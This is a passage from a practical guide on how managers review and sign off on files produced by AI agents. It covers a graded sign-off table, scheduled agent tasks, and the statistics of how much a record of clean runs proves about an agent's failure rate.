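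Some courts also require careful review. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a model rule, Part 161, that imposes this duty where a judge has adopted it. But the lawyer has no measurements of how often a particular tool invents a case or misreads an argument, so the lawyer has to check everything or accept a significant risk.

An auditor who signs an opinion is responsible for the evidence behind it, whoever or whatever prepared the working papers. *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), non-binding advice from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says that AI has become much better at building financial models in the past year but that the models it builds still need "close human review". Management consultants generally need no licence, so their duties to a client depend mostly on the contract and general law.

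Responsibility can become unclear inside a company. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the experiment with ALEX-3, calling the AI an employee lowered managers' sense of individual accountability for errors by 9 percentage points and raised the accountability they assigned to the AI by 8. It is better to decide before the run starts who will sign off, so that this person can set aside time for the review.

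### A graded sign-off

How much review a file needs depends on what people will do with it. The levels below are a practical suggestion, not an established standard.

| Use | Who signs | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Private draft that only the requester reads | Nobody | Read it through, and check any fact before using it elsewhere |
| Internal decision | The person who requested the work | Check the premise, the totals, the row counts, every figure that could change the decision and the sources behind the recommendation |
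| External or regulated document | A named person with the authority and knowledge to judge it | Check every material figure, citation and commitment, and have a second person review the file against the sources |

A file moves up a level if a mistake in it could cause serious harm. A payroll file, for example, stays inside the company, but a mistake in it could leave staff unpaid, so it belongs in the last row. A private draft also moves up when someone copies a figure from it into a board presentation. People easily forget this because the copied figure no longer looks like part of a draft.

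The person who signs should record which version of the file they checked, what they compared it with and what they left unchecked. For the budget variance, the note might read, "Total and all lines of $2,000 or more matched to the ledger export. Explanations from email not checked." If anyone, including the agent, changes the file afterwards, the signature no longer covers it. The reviewer can then compare the two versions and check only the differences.

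### Scheduled tasks

ChatGPT Work can repeat a task on a schedule or start it when something happens. OpenAI gives the example of updating a presentation when new feedback arrives by email. It also suggests having the agent check dashboards each morning and send a report, which could reach its readers before anyone has reviewed it. The scheduled run should end with a draft for someone to review, unless an error would be harmless.

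A scheduled run may also have access to different files from the run the manager tested. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that a task created in a project can't access uploaded files or files stored in that project. A budget variance report that worked in a project chat could therefore fail when scheduled because the agent can't open the budget. The manager should test the scheduled version too.

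#### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails on a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, the highest failure rate compatible with the record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Unless n is small, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

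| Clean, fully checked runs | Failure rate that the record still allows | Time needed for a monthly task |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 30 | 10% | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 3% | More than 8 years |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years |

An agent that fails one run in ten still has about a 4 per cent chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. So 30 clean runs can't rule out a 10 per cent failure rate with much confidence, though the true rate may be far lower.

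The rule also assumes that the reviewer would have noticed every failure. If the reviewer catches only 60 per cent of bad runs, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (30 × 0.6), or about 17 per cent. Reviewers are especially likely to miss errors in repeated work, because a good record makes them less watchful. The radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 faults when silently faulty code came straight after code that visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative.

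#### When to start counting again

An agent's track record starts over with each new model version, even one that is better on average, because the new version may fail on different tasks. The maker can also change the harness, and *From Process to Evidence* warns that performance is often unstable even within a named version. A manager who keeps the inputs and approved files from past months can rerun the task after a change and compare the results with the approved files. With twelve old ledgers, the manager can run twelve tests in a day, though these tests can't show how the agent will handle something new.

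An agent's track record on a repeated task is weaker evidence when the inputs change, as they do with December's year-end adjustments, even if the agent stays the same. A new accounting system or column layout is a reason to start the record again.

If the manager finds an error that earlier reviews missed, they should look for it in every past report and count each run that contained it as a failure. One failure in 30 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 15 per cent. If the manager then rewrites the brief to prevent the error, they should start a new record for the new brief.

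#### Checking less as the record grows

For an internal report, the manager might check the first twelve runs in full. After that, a script can check the totals and row counts every month, and the manager can trace the decisive figures. One run in four, chosen at random, can still get a full check. If an error recurs every month and only a full check can reveal it, the chance of it going unnoticed for a year is about 3 per cent when full checks always catch it, and 14 per cent when they catch it 60 per cent of the time. Only the fully checked runs count towards n.

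Some events should trigger a full check even if the document wasn't drawn for one, such as a new model, an unfamiliar account code, a total outside its usual range or a new kind of entry on the "Doubts" sheet. External and regulated documents should get the full review every time, because even 25 years of clean monthly reports would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1 per cent.
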